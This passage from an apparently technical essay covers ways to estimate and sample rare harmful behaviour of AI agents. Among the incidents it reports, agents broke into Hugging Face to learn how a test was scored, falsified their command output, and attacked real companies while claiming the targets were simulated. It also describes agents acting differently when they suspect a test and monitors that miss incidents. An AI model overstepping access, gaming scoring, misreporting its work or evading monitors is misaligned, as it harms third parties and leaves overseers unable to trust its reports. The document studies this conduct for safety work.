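Another message asks for major social networking tools, and a hit is a reply that mentions ChatGPT. In a typical true hit, the model lists tools by category, with ChatGPT under artificial intelligence. The best selected prompt instead made the model introduce itself as ChatGPT. Contrastive twist learning produced realistic lists with a reverse KL of only 3.9, but its forward KL was 23.7. Each sample looks right on its own, but the samples as a whole leave out or badly underrepresent much of what the model really does when it mentions ChatGPT. The example of the agent that always skips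 the runbook has the same fault, which nobody could detect by reading the samples.

### Choosing a sampler without true samples

A tester who has written 1,000 prompts usually has no true samples to compare them with. Xun and colleagues found that the best way to choose is to estimate reverse KL, which takes only the sampler's own hits. For a candidate $q$, the score is

$$\log q(S) + \text{average over its hits of } \log \frac{p(\text{reply})}{q(\text{reply})} = \log p(S) - \mathrm{KL}(q_S \,\|\, p_S).$$

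The base rate $p(S)$ is unknown but the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest score has the lowest reverse KL. The researchers drew only 16 replies per prompt, so a prompt could score highest by luck. To reduce this risk, their preferred version moves each candidate's average towards the average of all the candidates, and moves it further when the candidate has few hits.

Choosing prompts by hit rate worked much worse. One task was to sample reviews of *The Old Man and the Sea* that contain an em dash. The prompt with the best hit rate told the model to use em dashes as heading markers. 99% of its replies contained one, but its reverse KL was 32.9. The prompt with the lowest reverse KL, 16.0, asked for dashes within ordinary prose and had a hit rate of only 17%.

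Like reverse KL itself, the score barely changes when a sampler misses a whole kind of accident.

Mixing several samplers helps because a mixture can produce any run that one of its members can. Suppose two altered disk-space agents always delete the table, but one always skips the runbook and the other always reads it. Each has an infinite forward KL because it never produces the other's runs. Xun and colleagues weight each member by the exponential of its average log-ratio, $\log(p/q)$. The ratio is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 for the agent that skips the runbook and 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.000098 for the one that reads it, so they get 67% and 33% of the runs, which exactly matches the true proportions.

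The weights are exact here only because the two agents never produce the same run. Runs from real prompts overlap, and the prompts together may still miss some harmful runs. On the benchmark, mixtures of prompts had a lower forward KL than the single best prompt and about the same reverse KL. Adding prompts beyond 16 helped little. With equal weights, reverse KL rose once a mixture had more than four prompts, because the worse prompts counted as much as the better ones.

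Angell and colleagues compose a sampler with the original model by mixing their token probabilities and letting the original model finish the reply. Xun and colleagues found that composing a sampler with the original model lowered both divergences on average for every method they tried it on. The least faithful samplers generally improved the most, probably because they push too hard towards the behavior.

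### Larger models and judged behaviors

The researchers repeated the test with two much larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, on two tasks each. Training would have taken too much compute at this size, so they tried only the other methods. All of these still had high divergences. On the small model, steering always reached the required hit rate for em dashes, Chinese characters, swearing and repeated words, but never for goblins, ChatGPT or "it's not X, it's Y", however common the behavior was. Steering's reverse KL for Chinese characters was 11.9 on the small model, 14.8 on Qwen3.8-27B and 37.5 on Gemma.

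The tests also covered two behaviors that need a judge, taken from WeirdChat, a catalog of odd model behavior. In one, the small model directly encourages the user to commit suicide, and in the other it claims to have a body. Replies could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and a reply counted as a hit only if two language models agreed that it was one. Every method did worse than on the main tasks, although the base rates, about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 1,200, were not especially low. An explicit instruction to encourage suicide never reached the 10% hit rate. Plain fine-tuning reached it on both behaviors, but only after training long enough to overfit to its 696 and 2,860 true hits.

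Length is part of the reason, because KL adds up over the tokens of a reply. A KL of 0.2 per token adds up to 10 over 50 tokens and 400 over 2,000.

### What a test for agents would need

All of these results concern single replies to a fixed message, and most of the behaviors are simple strings. Nobody has yet run a comparable test on agents, and the main obstacle is collecting enough true samples. Collecting 500 harmful runs of the disk-space agent would take about 34 million runs, or over 600 years of agent time at ten minutes each. A first test would have to use an agent that causes harm more often. If one run in 100 were harmful, 50,000 runs would be enough, and they would take under four days on 100 copies of a simulated server. A program could then label each run by checking the state of the database, just as text-matching rules label the replies.

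KL over the full text would be a poor score for long runs, because harmless differences in wording would add up, as they do in importance weights. Reasoning adds to the problem, because Angell and colleagues' formula for reasoning models includes the reasoning tokens in the weight even when the judge is given only the answer. A test could instead group runs by their important decisions and compare each group's share of the runs. Grouping can never increase the divergence, and 250 true samples would be enough to estimate a share of 67% to within about three points. But someone has to choose the groups, and a route that nobody thought of would be counted in one of them without being noticed, so the full-text score would still be worth reporting.

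The hit-rate requirement would also have to change. The backup is broken in only 5% of runs, so even a sampler that always made the agent delete the table would fail a 10% threshold. The test could instead set the threshold on deletions, or compare each sampler's harm rate with the highest rate the environment allows.

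## Which situations lead to harm

A sampler that starts from one task can show what the agent typically did when that task ended in harm. Deployed agents get many different tasks, so a developer also needs to know which tasks the accidents come from. That depends on how often each task comes up and how dangerous it is. Most of the evidence concerns replies to single prompts, although one November 2026 study uses agents.

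Let $s$ be the situation, meaning everything that is settled before the agent's first action, such as the task, the instructions and the files it will find. The harm posterior then covers pairs of a situation and a run:

$$p(s, \text{run} \mid S) = \frac{p(s)\; p(\text{run} \mid s)\; \mathbf{1}[\text{run} \in S]}{p(S)}$$

Adding up over the runs gives the share of harm that comes from each situation,

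$$p(s \mid S) = \frac{p(s)\; p(S \mid s)}{p(S)},$$

where $p(S \mid s)$ is the base rate in that situation and $p(S)$ is the average over all situations. If the state of the backup counts as part of the disk-space agent's situation, the 5% of servers with a broken backup account for all the harm.

Suppose an office agent sometimes sends a confidential file to an outsider. Out of a million tasks, 100,000 are routine emails, and the agent makes the mistake in 0.1% of them. Another 1,000 involve setting up a shared folder with a new partner company, and it makes the mistake in 10% of those. Each kind of task produces 100 leaks, so a search for the most dangerous task would find only the shared folders and miss the emails, which cause half of the harm.

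The shares change with the assumed frequency of the folder tasks, even though the agent stays the same:

| Assumed frequency of folder tasks | Share of leaks from folder tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| As common as emails (a test set with equal numbers of each) | 99% |

Rejection sampling still works here. The tester draws a situation from the distribution $p(s)$, runs the agent once and keeps the run if it is harmful. If the situations come from another distribution $q(s)$, each run's importance weight is multiplied by $p(s)/q(s)$. An error in $p(s)$ changes only the share of harmful runs that come from each situation. The proportions within a situation stay correct because $p(s)$ is the same for every run in it.

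### Investigator agents

An investigator agent is a language model that writes prompts meant to elicit a chosen behavior from another model. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained investigators against Llama-3.1 8B. In the simplest version, the behavior is an exact reply $y$, and the investigator learns a distribution $q$ over prompts $x$ that maximizes

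$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(y \mid x)] + \beta_1 H(q) + \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(x)].$$

The first term rewards prompts that reliably produce the reply, and the entropy $H(q)$ rewards variety. The last term rewards prompts that read like ordinary text, since $p(x)$ is the probability that the target model would write the prompt. When $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both one, the expression equals $\log p(y) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(x \mid y))$, so the best investigator would sample exactly from the posterior over prompts given the reply.

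The prior in that posterior is how plausible a prompt is as text, which may have little to do with how often anyone sends it. The prior also had much less influence in practice than the posterior's formula gives it. An experiment on ordinary web text used $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$, for which the best distribution is proportional to $p(y \mid x)^{1.67}\, p(x)^{0.17}$. Under that distribution, a prompt that is a million times less likely as text than another with the same $p(y \mid x)$ still has about a tenth of its probability.

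Training starts with a dataset of prompts. The target model replies to each one, and the investigator learns to predict the prompt from the reply. If the behavior were common enough in the data, this stage alone would approximate a posterior, with the dataset as the prior. But when it was tested on 50 harmful requests, the best of 25 prompts got a harmful answer for only 42% of them.

Li and colleagues then trained the investigator on pairs of its own prompts to prefer the one that made the target reply more likely. This raised the success rate to 98%, but some investigators mostly told the model to repeat the target reply. To get more variety, they trained several investigators in turn, penalizing each one for prompts that the earlier ones tended to use. A mixture of four investigators still succeeded on 98% of requests, and entropy rose from 0.30 to 2.08.

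Li and colleagues describe the repeated procedure as approximating posterior sampling in the limit. However, the target is the posterior when both weights are one, and at those weights the penalty disappears because its strength is $\beta_1 - \beta_2$. With the weights they used, the prompts show varied ways to elicit the behavior, but their proportions don't match those of any natural population of prompts.

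The starting dataset also affected how well the prompts worked on a different model. WildChat includes some real users' attempts to break models' safety training, while UltraChat is entirely synthetic. Investigators that started from either dataset succeeded on all 50 requests against Llama-3.1 8B. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same prompts from the WildChat investigator worked for 26% of requests, and those from the UltraChat investigator worked for none.

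### The propensity bound

Training an investigator by trial and error is difficult when the behavior is rare. Suppose one prompt gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and another once in a million. If the investigator samples 100 replies to each prompt, both will almost certainly score zero, so it can't learn that the first is 100 times more dangerous.

Transluce, a nonprofit lab, addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025). 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes Transluce's propensity bound as a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's replies meet a criterion written in plain language. Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that they sample from a separate proposal model, which gives the investigator a smoother reward.

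For a yes-or-no criterion, the score that Xun and colleagues use to choose between samplers is a bound of this kind. It is lower than the logarithm of the true rate by the reverse KL divergence between the proposal's distribution of harmful replies and the model's own. If that divergence is 2 for both prompts in the example, the bounds on their rates are about 1 in 74,000 and 1 in 7.4 million, so the investigator can tell which prompt is more dangerous.

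But the divergence may differ between prompts. A prompt that leads to a kind of harm the proposal rarely generates will get a low bound, and the investigator will move away from it. Even with a perfect bound, an investigator that maximizes it would look for the prompts with the highest rates of harm and so produce only a collection of examples. To get the posterior, one would still have to multiply each prompt's rate of harm by how often the prompt occurs.

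Schwettmann also described preliminary work that varies features of a scenario one at a time to see how each affects the behavior. This work is closer to what a developer needs because it estimates $p(S \mid s)$ across a range of situations, including harmless ones.

### WeirdChat

In July 2026, Transluce released *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of behaviors it found by automated search in six open-weight models. The catalog contains over 1,300 patterns and more than 175,000 annotated transcripts, each a reply to a single user prompt. In one transcript, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. In another, Nemotron 3 Ultra suggests that two friends seal a promise by cutting their forearms.

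The researchers searched in two ways. The white-box search used the model's internals to evolve prompts toward a behavior, and the black-box search generated many prompts and tested them. The researchers then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many more replies to estimate how often each pattern produced the behavior. Some behaviors appeared in about 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them.

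A judge model checked each reply against a list of yes-or-no questions. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. Automated search tends to find errors like this because a prompt that produces a false positive scores as well as one that elicits the real behavior. People reviewed the transcripts the search found, and the researchers revised the questions until the judge's verdicts matched the reviewers'.

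WeirdChat is a collection of examples, each with a rate. The rates estimate $p(S \mid s)$, but the catalog doesn't include $p(s)$. One therefore can't conclude from 100 patterns about self-harm and ten about switching languages that self-harm is the more common problem. The number of patterns depends on which behaviors the researchers looked for and how hard they searched.

A black-box search could produce a posterior over prompts with little extra work. If the tester draws all the prompts from one fixed generator, gets one reply to each, and keeps every prompt that gets a harmful reply, the search is rejection sampling. The kept prompts are exact samples from the generator's distribution conditioned on harm. A white-box search changes the distribution of prompts as it runs, so its samples would need importance weights.

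### Estimating rare harm across many inputs

Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs starts by specifying a distribution of inputs. They used eight distributions, including random hexadecimal digits and English words in random order, according to the Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. Each token was drawn independently, and all the randomness came from the input.

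One of their methods does approximate a posterior over inputs. It takes a random walk through the possible inputs and visits each with probability proportional to

$$p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T},$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the unwanted token and $T$ controls how strongly the walk favors high scores. This is a softened posterior, and importance weights correct it. Another method never looks for a harmful input at all. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts, recombines the parts from different inputs, and counts how many combinations would produce the token.

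The sampling methods were more accurate in the tests, but they can't find some events. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but anyone can easily estimate how likely that output is by treating the hash as random. A developer can learn from such an estimate that harm will happen, but not which situations lead to it. The recombination method also produces overestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to its assumption that the two parts are independent when they are only uncorrelated.

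A developer may have only 1,000 test prompts but expect users to send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from each test prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a reply to it shows the behavior. They take the ten highest values in the test set and fit a straight line between $-\log(-\log p)$ and the logarithm of the number of prompts.

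Suppose the worst 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the worst 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these thresholds are −13.8 and −9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts brings the logarithm a third closer to zero. Two more increases bring it to −4.1, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should elicit the behavior about 1.7% of the time.

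The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 90,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast for the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. Multiple-choice answers may not reliably predict what an agent would do.

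These forecasts give the size of the worst risk but don't identify the prompt that causes it. They also assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure elicitation probabilities, and Angell and colleagues later combined it with forecasting. They estimated the risk for 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests and used it to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, with good results. But the set consisted of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, split at random, so paraphrases of the same request probably ended up on both sides. Real users' requests would resemble the tested ones less closely.

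### Agents that protect an assigned goal

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, systematically varied the situation and included agent runs. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 252 conflicts in which it could protect a goal only by doing something harmful. The conflicts paired each of 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths, with each of 18 harms, from sending a false status message to leaving someone to die.

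In the first test, the model read a description of each conflict a few lines long and gave a one-letter answer. The researchers also had the model compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another, and used these comparisons to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. A formula that added the effects of importance and severity explained 56% of the variation between conflicts not used to fit it, and nearly as much when the goals or harms were entirely new. The risk in an untested situation may therefore be partly predictable from the goal and the harm involved.

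For 94 of the conflicts, they built a simulated office with a mailbox of eight messages and tools for sending mail, publishing notices and changing settings. The agent could end a run by taking the harmful action or by declining, and both counted as resolving the conflict. It could also do something else, such as choosing a harmless alternative. The rate of harm is then a product:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = p(\text{resolved}) \times p(\text{harmful} \mid \text{resolved})$$

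Each version of the office had 1,880 runs.

| What the agent starts with | Runs that resolve the conflict | Resolved runs that are harmful | All runs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open messages and a note naming the harmful action | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% |
| Open messages, no note | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% |
| Unopened messages | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% |

The last version is the most like an ordinary agent task. The agent caused harm in 2.8% of runs, explicitly refused in about 13%, and never resolved the conflict in the other 84%. Hardly any of those unresolved runs hit the limit of 16 tool calls. The low harm rate is therefore not evidence that the agent usually refuses to do harm, and a more capable agent that read its mail more thoroughly might face the conflict much more often. The 25.4% in the middle row is a rough estimate of how often this model causes harm once it has the facts.

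The form of the question mattered as much as its content. In one conflict, the model could avoid ten minutes offline by sending its company's model weights to an outsider. In the version that was a few lines long, it preferred to do so with 84% probability. When a longer scenario presented the same choice as two lettered options, the probability was below 0.1%. When the model had to describe its next step in words or call a tool, it chose the harmful action all ten times. A distribution of situations therefore has to cover both the tasks and how they are presented to the agent.

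The totals also depend on a prior, because Jaipersaud and Creager gave every conflict the same number of runs. When they allowed for the choice of goals and harms, the resolution rate still clearly fell from row to row, but the drop in the harmful share of resolved runs was no longer clear and might not appear with a different set of conflicts. The labels are uncertain too, since one author disagreed with the judge model's labels on 5 of 30 runs.

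### Choosing a distribution of situations

Nobody knows which tasks people will give agents next year, so one can object that $p(s \mid S)$ has no correct value to estimate. The estimate matters a great deal for the office agent, because the folder tasks could account for 9% or 91% of the leaks depending on how common we guess they are.

Developers with many users can start from logs of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took logged conversations from OpenAI's earlier models, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the study covered about 1.3 million conversations. Predicted rates of misbehavior typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5,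 and by a factor of about ten in the worst cases. Williams and colleagues also got useful predictions from public chat datasets, so outsiders can do something similar.

That accuracy is good evidence that past use can stand in for near-future use, at least in chat. The evidence is weaker for rare harms. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 13 times in 1.3 million, and one that occurs once in a million would have a 27% chance of not appearing. The logs came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also can't include tasks that people won't attempt until a more capable model exists. Testing an agent also requires responses from its tools, which OpenAI simulates in its tests of coding agents.

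A language model can instead play the users and invent tasks that no log contains. Jones and colleagues generated their prompts this way, and automated audits with several turns of conversation do the same. But how often each situation appears then depends on that model and its instructions. Simulated users are therefore better for finding situations and measuring the rate of harm in each than for estimating how common each one is.

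A tester can also report results under several priors. In Eshra and colleagues' tests of very long replies, the choice of prompts reversed the ranking of two models. With prompts from one small model's vocabulary, the estimate was 9.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.9% for Nemotron Nano 9B. With prompts from each model's own vocabulary, it was 1.9% for Mistral and 54.5% for Nemotron. Eshra and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behavior rare under every such distribution.

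A tester who has recorded the rate of harm in each kind of situation can try another prior without new runs. For the office agent, the rates of 10% and 0.1% imply that folder tasks cause most of the leaks whenever they make up more than about one task in 100. A company could check its own use against that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on a single forecast for everyone.

Reweighting cannot recover situations the tester never tried. Averages also help little against an attacker, who can choose the most dangerous situation every time. ARC suggests using a distribution so wide that any future input has some probability, which could in principle expose a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Such a distribution is suited to finding out whether harm can happen anywhere, but the shares of harm it gives would not predict those in real use.

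## Wrong labels and missing runs

The disk-space example has so far assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. A more realistic judge might catch 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flag one harmless run in 1,000. Out of ten million runs, it would flag 134 of the 149 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only 1.3% of the flagged runs would be harmful, so someone who read them to learn about accidents would mostly be reading mislabeled runs.

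Let $c$ be the share of harmful runs that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. Flagged runs come from these two sources, so the share that is really harmful is

$$p(S \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{c\,p(S)}{c\,p(S) + f\,(1-p(S))}.$$

Half the flagged runs are harmful when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires

$$f = \frac{c\,p(S)}{1-p(S)} = 0.0000134,$$

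or one false flag in about 75,000 harmless runs. For 90% of the flagged runs to be harmful, the rate has to be about one in 670,000. Catching more of the real harm hardly helps. A judge that caught all of it but still wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 would raise the harmful share from 1.3% to 1.5%.

What the flagged runs seem to have in common depends on which harmless runs the judge gets wrong:

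| Harmless runs that the judge wrongly flags | Flagged runs that skip the runbook |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| A random 1 in 1,000 | 2.9% |
| 5% of those that skip the runbook, and no others | 99.6% |

The last two judges make the same number of mistakes, but skipping the runbook looks almost irrelevant with one and like the source of all harm with the other. Missed harm distorts the result less in this example. If the judge had no false flags and all its misses were accidents in which the agent read the runbook, the agent would have skipped the runbook in 75% of the flagged runs.

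Ordinary checks of a judge use too few runs to reveal such error rates. If a judge makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless runs that people have labelled, its false-flag rate is probably below 0.3%, but with a rate of 0.3%, only 0.4% of the runs it flags would be harmful. Showing that the rate is below one in 75,000 would take about 224,000 harmless runs without an error. Reading 100 of the flagged runs and counting how many are harmful is much easier.

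### Search finds the judge's mistakes

A search that rewards flagged runs can make the problem of wrong labels worse by favoring harmless agents that the judge flags by mistake. Suppose the judge flags half of all runs in which the agent's final report mentions removing a production table, even if the agent removed only an old copy. A tester compares two altered agents. The first always deletes the live table, but the backup usually works, so the judge flags only 4.6% of its runs. The second does no harm but always writes a misleading report that mentions removing a production table, so the judge flags half of its runs. The harmless agent would score about 11 times as high in the search. WeirdChat's false alarm about ice was a mild case of this problem.

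Importance weights don't solve this, because they correct for how the runs were sampled but not for the judge's mistakes. They can even hide the problem, as with the reckless agent from the earlier example, which causes harm once in 44 runs. With the original judge, about 95% of its flagged runs are really harmful, so a tester who read some of them would be reassured. But a harmless run in which the agent reads the runbook has a weight of nearly 10, while most of the harmful runs have weights of about 0.0004. After weighting, the harmful share is 1.3% again. The tester has to remove the false flags before applying the weights, which takes much less work with this agent because only one in 20 flagged runs is a false flag.

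### Ways to get better labels

The WeirdChat researchers revised their judge's instructions until its verdicts agreed with people's. This is hardest to do when the behavior is rare or vague. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used language models to search the records of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human gave ten hits, of which three to six were real. A search for agents interested in tampering with their own records gave about 20% under a strict reading and about 50% under looser criteria.

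Another remedy is to check the outcome in the environment, as the script that inspects the backup does. A judge that reads only the record of a run may be misled by what the agent wrote. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the model's reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In another incident, the monitor reacted only to the model's remarks about the harm, perhaps because the actions alone didn't show that any harm had occurred.

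An outcome check has to run where the agent can't alter its result. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents falsified the output of some of their own commands, although only in small tests. The check also has to cover everything that matters. OpenAI's scoring program checked whether an agent submitted the right answer but not how the agent got it, so it would have passed an agent that cheated.

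A second judge can review the runs that the first one flags. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, the harmful share of flagged runs rises from 1.3% to 92%. If it repeats half of the first judge's false flags, the share rises only to 2.4%. Two copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that deliberately wrote an innocent-sounding description for a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository. The model that analyzed the run did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem.

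### Harm that nobody noticed

Even with perfect labels, a collection of real incidents contains only the ones that somebody noticed. If $d(\text{run})$ is the chance that someone notices a harmful run, the recorded incidents follow the distribution

$$p(\text{run} \mid S, \text{noticed}) = \frac{p(\text{run} \mid S)\; d(\text{run})}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average of $d$ over all harmful runs. A deleted table stops a service within minutes, but a confidential file can sit in an outsider's inbox without anyone knowing. If the two kinds of failure are equally common, and people notice 90% of the loud ones and 10% of the quiet ones, the records will contain nine loud failures for each quiet one.

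Counting each recorded incident as one divided by its chance of being noticed would restore the right proportions, as importance weights do. These chances are hard to measure. A tester can plant known failures and see how many the monitor catches, but this works only for kinds of failure that someone has thought of. Reading unflagged runs at random is impractical when harm is rare. The disk-space judge misses about 15 harmful runs in ten million, so a random sample would have to be very large to include one.

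The chance of detecting a failure can depend on the behavior an investigator wants to study. Anthropic tested its monitor on three incidents. The monitor would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model had argued away the evidence of harm. A collection of failures found by this monitor would therefore contain too few cases of a model explaining away harm it caused, the behavior that worried Anthropic most.

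Wider searches help find missed incidents. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs. In August, it found a fourth in records that the review had missed, and then searched about 481 million records. A first pass selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and the first pass could miss harm that left no sign of internet access.

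OpenAI's agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May 2026, according to a company presentation that Wijk and colleagues describe. A security investigation began on July 5, after the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage. The commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the severe failures inside OpenAI are known only because the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. That may be true of the public, but OpenAI was already investigating some of the activity because of the outage. In both cases, people responded to conspicuous harm that was only part of a longer history. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log incidents systematically. Such logs would reduce the bias toward conspicuous failures to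 the extent that they also included failures with no visible victim.

### Finding failures from users' reactions

Users can notice harm that a developer didn't think to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses their reactions to find such harm. Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, looking for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then check whether the assistant did anything wrong that might explain the change, and group the problems they find into themes.

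In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant wrote one that deleted whole rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and lost the data. In another case, the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system caught this only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

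Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Searching them is therefore more efficient, but most violations may be in other conversations. If the mood worsens in one conversation in ten, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they account for only about 18% of the conversations with violations. They would also seldom include misbehavior that users enjoy, such as flattery.

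More capable judges agreed more closely with human experts about how serious a problem was, and they were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. But Sheahan measured this on a test set with more problem cases than real traffic contains. If half of a test set is harmful, 99.9% of the runs that the disk-space judge flags are really harmful. In the agent's ordinary runs, only 1.3% of the runs it flags are harmful.

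The method reproduced known differences between models, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. Problems like this should be the easiest for it to find, because users react to a cold tone at once. All of this evidence comes from chats, but an agent that works alone for ten hours has no user whose mood could change.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and records of about 1,300 runs, including the agents' written reasoning. Most of these records came from a search for agents that had used the board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had used it, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

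The investigators had a language model tag the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
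| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The tags support this only loosely, because nearly as many agents were tagged as looking for solutions or records. The investigators also had no time to check the tags carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the tags, was one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack.

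The table lacks a column for agents that didn't join. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board before the attack took part, which leaves about 50 that didn't. Tagging those 50 in the same way would show whether the attackers were more interested in the scoring program than the others were. They may not have been, because the board's largest projects were about fooling that program even before the attack. The investigators also couldn't rerun the agents under different conditions, because about 95% of the agents used an internal model that OpenAI had shut down and closed even to its own researchers.

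OpenAI's report compares the tasks that agents discussed on the board with all their tasks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the discussed tasks were among the hardest 22%. The 93% is informative only because we know what share of all tasks were that hard. From the two figures, a task in that group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as an easier one. This is good evidence that agents went to the board because their tasks were hard, but it doesn't explain why most of those on the board then attacked another company.

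### Claude's break-ins during tests

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real companies because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison".

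By September, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis and regretted relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. For Mythos 5, the researchers took each piece of output from the run and showed it, without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognize the evidence, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

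The motives differed between incidents, so a typical motive inferred from the pooled runs would not describe any of them well. When the researchers inserted questions into the record of Claude Opus 4.7's attack, the model answered 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but 75% of the time it also claimed to have permission. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping.

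A model's behavior is hard to judge from a single run. An internal research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name, which looked like good judgment. When the researchers reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns.

The assessment concentrates on runs that ended in harm. It lacks a matching set of runs in which the same models reached the internet in the same kind of test and left other people's systems alone. If the reasoning in such runs was just as biased, the bias would not explain why these seven ended in harm. Anthropic looked for milder forms of biased reasoning in training and found them in about 2% to 4% of episodes, but the training tasks were too different for those episodes to serve as the comparison.

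### Tests that the model recognizes

An investigator who wants more harmful runs than real incidents provide has to produce them in tests. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, those runs come from the posterior for test conditions, which may not match the one for real use. Suppose the disk-space agent suspects a test in 80% of test runs and behaves as usual in the other 20%. When it suspects a test, it might always read the runbook, or it might decide that nothing is real and skip the runbook half the time.

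| | Harmful runs per million | Harmful runs that skip the runbook |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 14.9 | 67% |
| Test, careful when suspicious | 7.0 | 29% |
| Test, careless when suspicious | 205 | 99% |

Anthropic's evidence suggests that models can act more carelessly when they believe they are in a simulation, although discussions of this problem usually concern models that act more carefully and so look safer than they are. Its researchers built a simulated version of the cybersecurity tests, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat everything around it as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The two newer models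 caused severe harm only when they had written that the environment was simulated.

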